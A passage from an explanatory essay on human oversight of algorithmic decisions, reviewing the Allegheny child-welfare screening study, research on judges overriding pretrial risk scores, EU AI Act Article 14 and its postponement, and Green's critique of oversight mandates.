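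Some public agencies have required people to review automated recommendations for years, so researchers can study how the decisions turned out. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from the home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

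The county later discovered that a software fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, often zeros. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the workers saw and the decision they made. The researchers could not ethically have caused such errors on purpose, so the fault let them study how workers responded to wrong advice when children's safety was at stake.

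The workers noticed more than a reviewer who simply followed the machine would have. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than displayed, compared with around 30% of the others. That is a skill of about 0.8 on the *d′* measure from the first section. The extra investigations also seem to have been justified. Among the investigated cases in this range, the agency later offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

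The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake, which is a small difference. A worker who wanted to close a marked case had to persuade a supervisor, and would have had to answer for it if a child came to harm. Investigating an unmarked case didn't require a supervisor's approval.

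The workers may not have noticed errors in the scores. They could hear the caller and open the county's records, which often held the correct values where the tool had read zeros. A worker who judged the case on that evidence would disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well, which is the question Bainbridge raised about the next generation of plant operators.

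Because the study is retrospective, it can't establish which feature of the arrangement made the overrides work. The recalculated score is a better prediction, but it can still be wrong about a family. Even so, the study is among the best evidence that people can correct a machine in real work, and it suggests that they need their own access to the facts, as these workers had. An engineer has similar access if she can query the old database herself instead of relying only on the agent's summary of it.

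The workers corrected many individual cases but apparently did not discover the fault that linked them. Gaube and colleagues would assign the job of finding such faults to different people. They distinguish between real-time oversight of single decisions, systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many decisions, and compliance oversight, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. If someone had tracked which scores the workers overrode most often, they might have found the fault sooner.

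### Judges who overrule risk scores

Judges also overrule automated advice often, but with worse results. In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the people it would have released, and released more than half of those it would have detained.

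A judge who detains more people will have less misconduct among those she releases, whether or not she can tell which defendants are riskier. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of people. Like *d′*, this comparison separates skill from strictness. They had no outcomes for detained defendants. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

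About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The judges had information that the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless, but it didn't help most of them.

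The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar-looking cases, but they used the extra information better. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people just after hearing that another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Years of experience made no visible difference, though the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

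Letting only the skilled judges overrule the algorithm would make sense, but a court would need a lot of data to identify them. Over nearly three and a half years, each judge in the study handled about 610 cases on average and overrode about 110 recommendations. To find out which of her staff improve an AI agent's plans, an engineering manager would need a similar number of refusals from each of them and some way to learn what the refused plans would have done.

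Results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases randomised by whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation about cash bail. Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 24% when they had. Seeing it changed some decisions but didn't make them more accurate. The decisions would have been worse if the algorithm or a large language model had replaced the judge.

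The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and judges imposed it in about 25%. The algorithm's extra errors were mostly recommendations of bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. It may have ranked defendants well and still been too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed that kind of error from their comparison by holding the release rate fixed. A person might therefore improve on an algorithm by correcting its strictness, even if she is worse at identifying dangerous defendants. The studies also involve different algorithms and courts, so this explanation is only a possibility.

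| Decision under review | How often people went against the machine | What is known about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions in Claude Code | 3% | Not reported |
| Plans in Claude Code | 39% | Not reported |
| Cases marked for mandatory investigation, Allegheny County | 34% | Somewhat more overrides where the marking was wrong |
| Release recommendations, mid-Atlantic city | 18% | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
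| Bail recommendations, Dane County | 24% | No gain from seeing the advice, but the algorithm alone did worse |

The rate at which people overrule a machine is evidently a poor measure of whether they were right to do so. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, finds that several studies report frequent overrides, so judges are not simply approving every recommendation. Recommendations can still put pressure on them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. Judges who release someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong, but they bear the blame alone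 if they ignored it. This affects their freedom to reject a recommendation, even though the law leaves the decision entirely to them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight of many such systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and it obliges providers (the companies that develop them) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what the overseers must be able to do:

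- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign human oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to do it.

These duties match several of the five conditions from the first section, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each decision or a detection rate that overseers must reach. It also requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and warnings about that bias only partly helped Skitka's students.

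The Act is stricter about identifying people by their faces or other physical traits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked together, did no better than people working alone.

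These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect six days earlier, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main fields for stand-alone systems, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The amendments left the wording of *Article 14* unchanged.

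*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, in the meantime, only contracts can settle whether a company's human fallback is real. The European Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have adapted court procedure to account for how hard it is to prove what an AI system did. A coding agent that moves a company's own database would probably fall outside the high-risk fields anyway, but an agent that screens job applicants could fall within them.

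Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much the word "effectively" requires. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares Article 14 with an older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can seem to satisfy the older rule by having a person sign each decision. Article 14 sets a higher standard because it requires oversight, and a person can take part in every decision without overseeing any of them. Someone who watches many decisions and steps into a few may protect people better than someone who signs them all.

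People overseeing AI agents may step in too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour isn't effective enough, providers would also have to design for oversight in advance. Reviewing a plan before the agent starts is a familiar way to do this, but a regulator would still have to find out whether the reviewer is any good. This is difficult partly because, according to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), good oversight depends on the choice, training and working conditions of the overseers as well as on the system. An inspector who quickly confirms that a stop button works still doesn't know whether a tired employee will press it.

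### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies call for. In the studies he reviewed, people mostly judged algorithms' advice badly and overrode it in ways that made decisions worse. Explanations of how an algorithm worked often led them to trust it more, even when it was wrong.

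Green's second objection is that the rules make flawed systems acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of a man named Loomis, whose judge had seen a risk score called COMPAS before sentencing him. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to use it if they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence. A score that is supposed to improve sentences has to change some of them, so its flaws can affect those sentences.

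Rules that require human review can also shift blame onto people with little power. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies that made the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had chosen to use a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time. A short calculation supports Green's point. Out of 100 matches, 4 would be right and 96 wrong. An investigator who accepted every right match and caught 90% of the wrong ones would still accept about 10 wrong matches, so roughly 70% of her accepted matches would point to an innocent person. No realistic amount of care by the investigator would make those matches a good enough reason for an arrest.

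Green wants institutions to oversee algorithms instead. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to explain in writing why it was suitable and give evidence that the people overseeing it could do their job. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught machines' errors in several studies, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. In one method, the machine produces a set of answers that has a known chance of including the right one. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and on some tasks this combination has been more accurate than a person choosing freely. Sterz and colleagues conclude that lawmakers need to say what effective oversight consists of, and they propose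 their four conditions as an answer.

In Angelova and colleagues' later study, most judges behaved as Green would predict, but a minority beat the algorithm, which shows that human discretion doesn't always fail. Green acknowledged that the Allegheny workers had overridden many errors. His claim, though, is about what governments can rely on, and they can't rely on a few good judges whom nobody has identified.

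The dispute is partly about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular recommendation. Gaube and colleagues also include the developers and compliance officers who look at a system over months, and they measure success by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. If a body reviewed an algorithm's record and withdrew the algorithm, they would call that human oversight and Green would call it institutional oversight, but both would approve of it.

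They differ more over what must happen before an agency uses an algorithm. Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the agency had shown that its overseers were effective. However, the best field evidence in favour of overseers came from a county that found a fault in its tool after putting it into service. An agency could gather some evidence earlier by testing staff on old cases with errors planted in the algorithm's advice, though the staff would know that no child's safety depended on their decisions.
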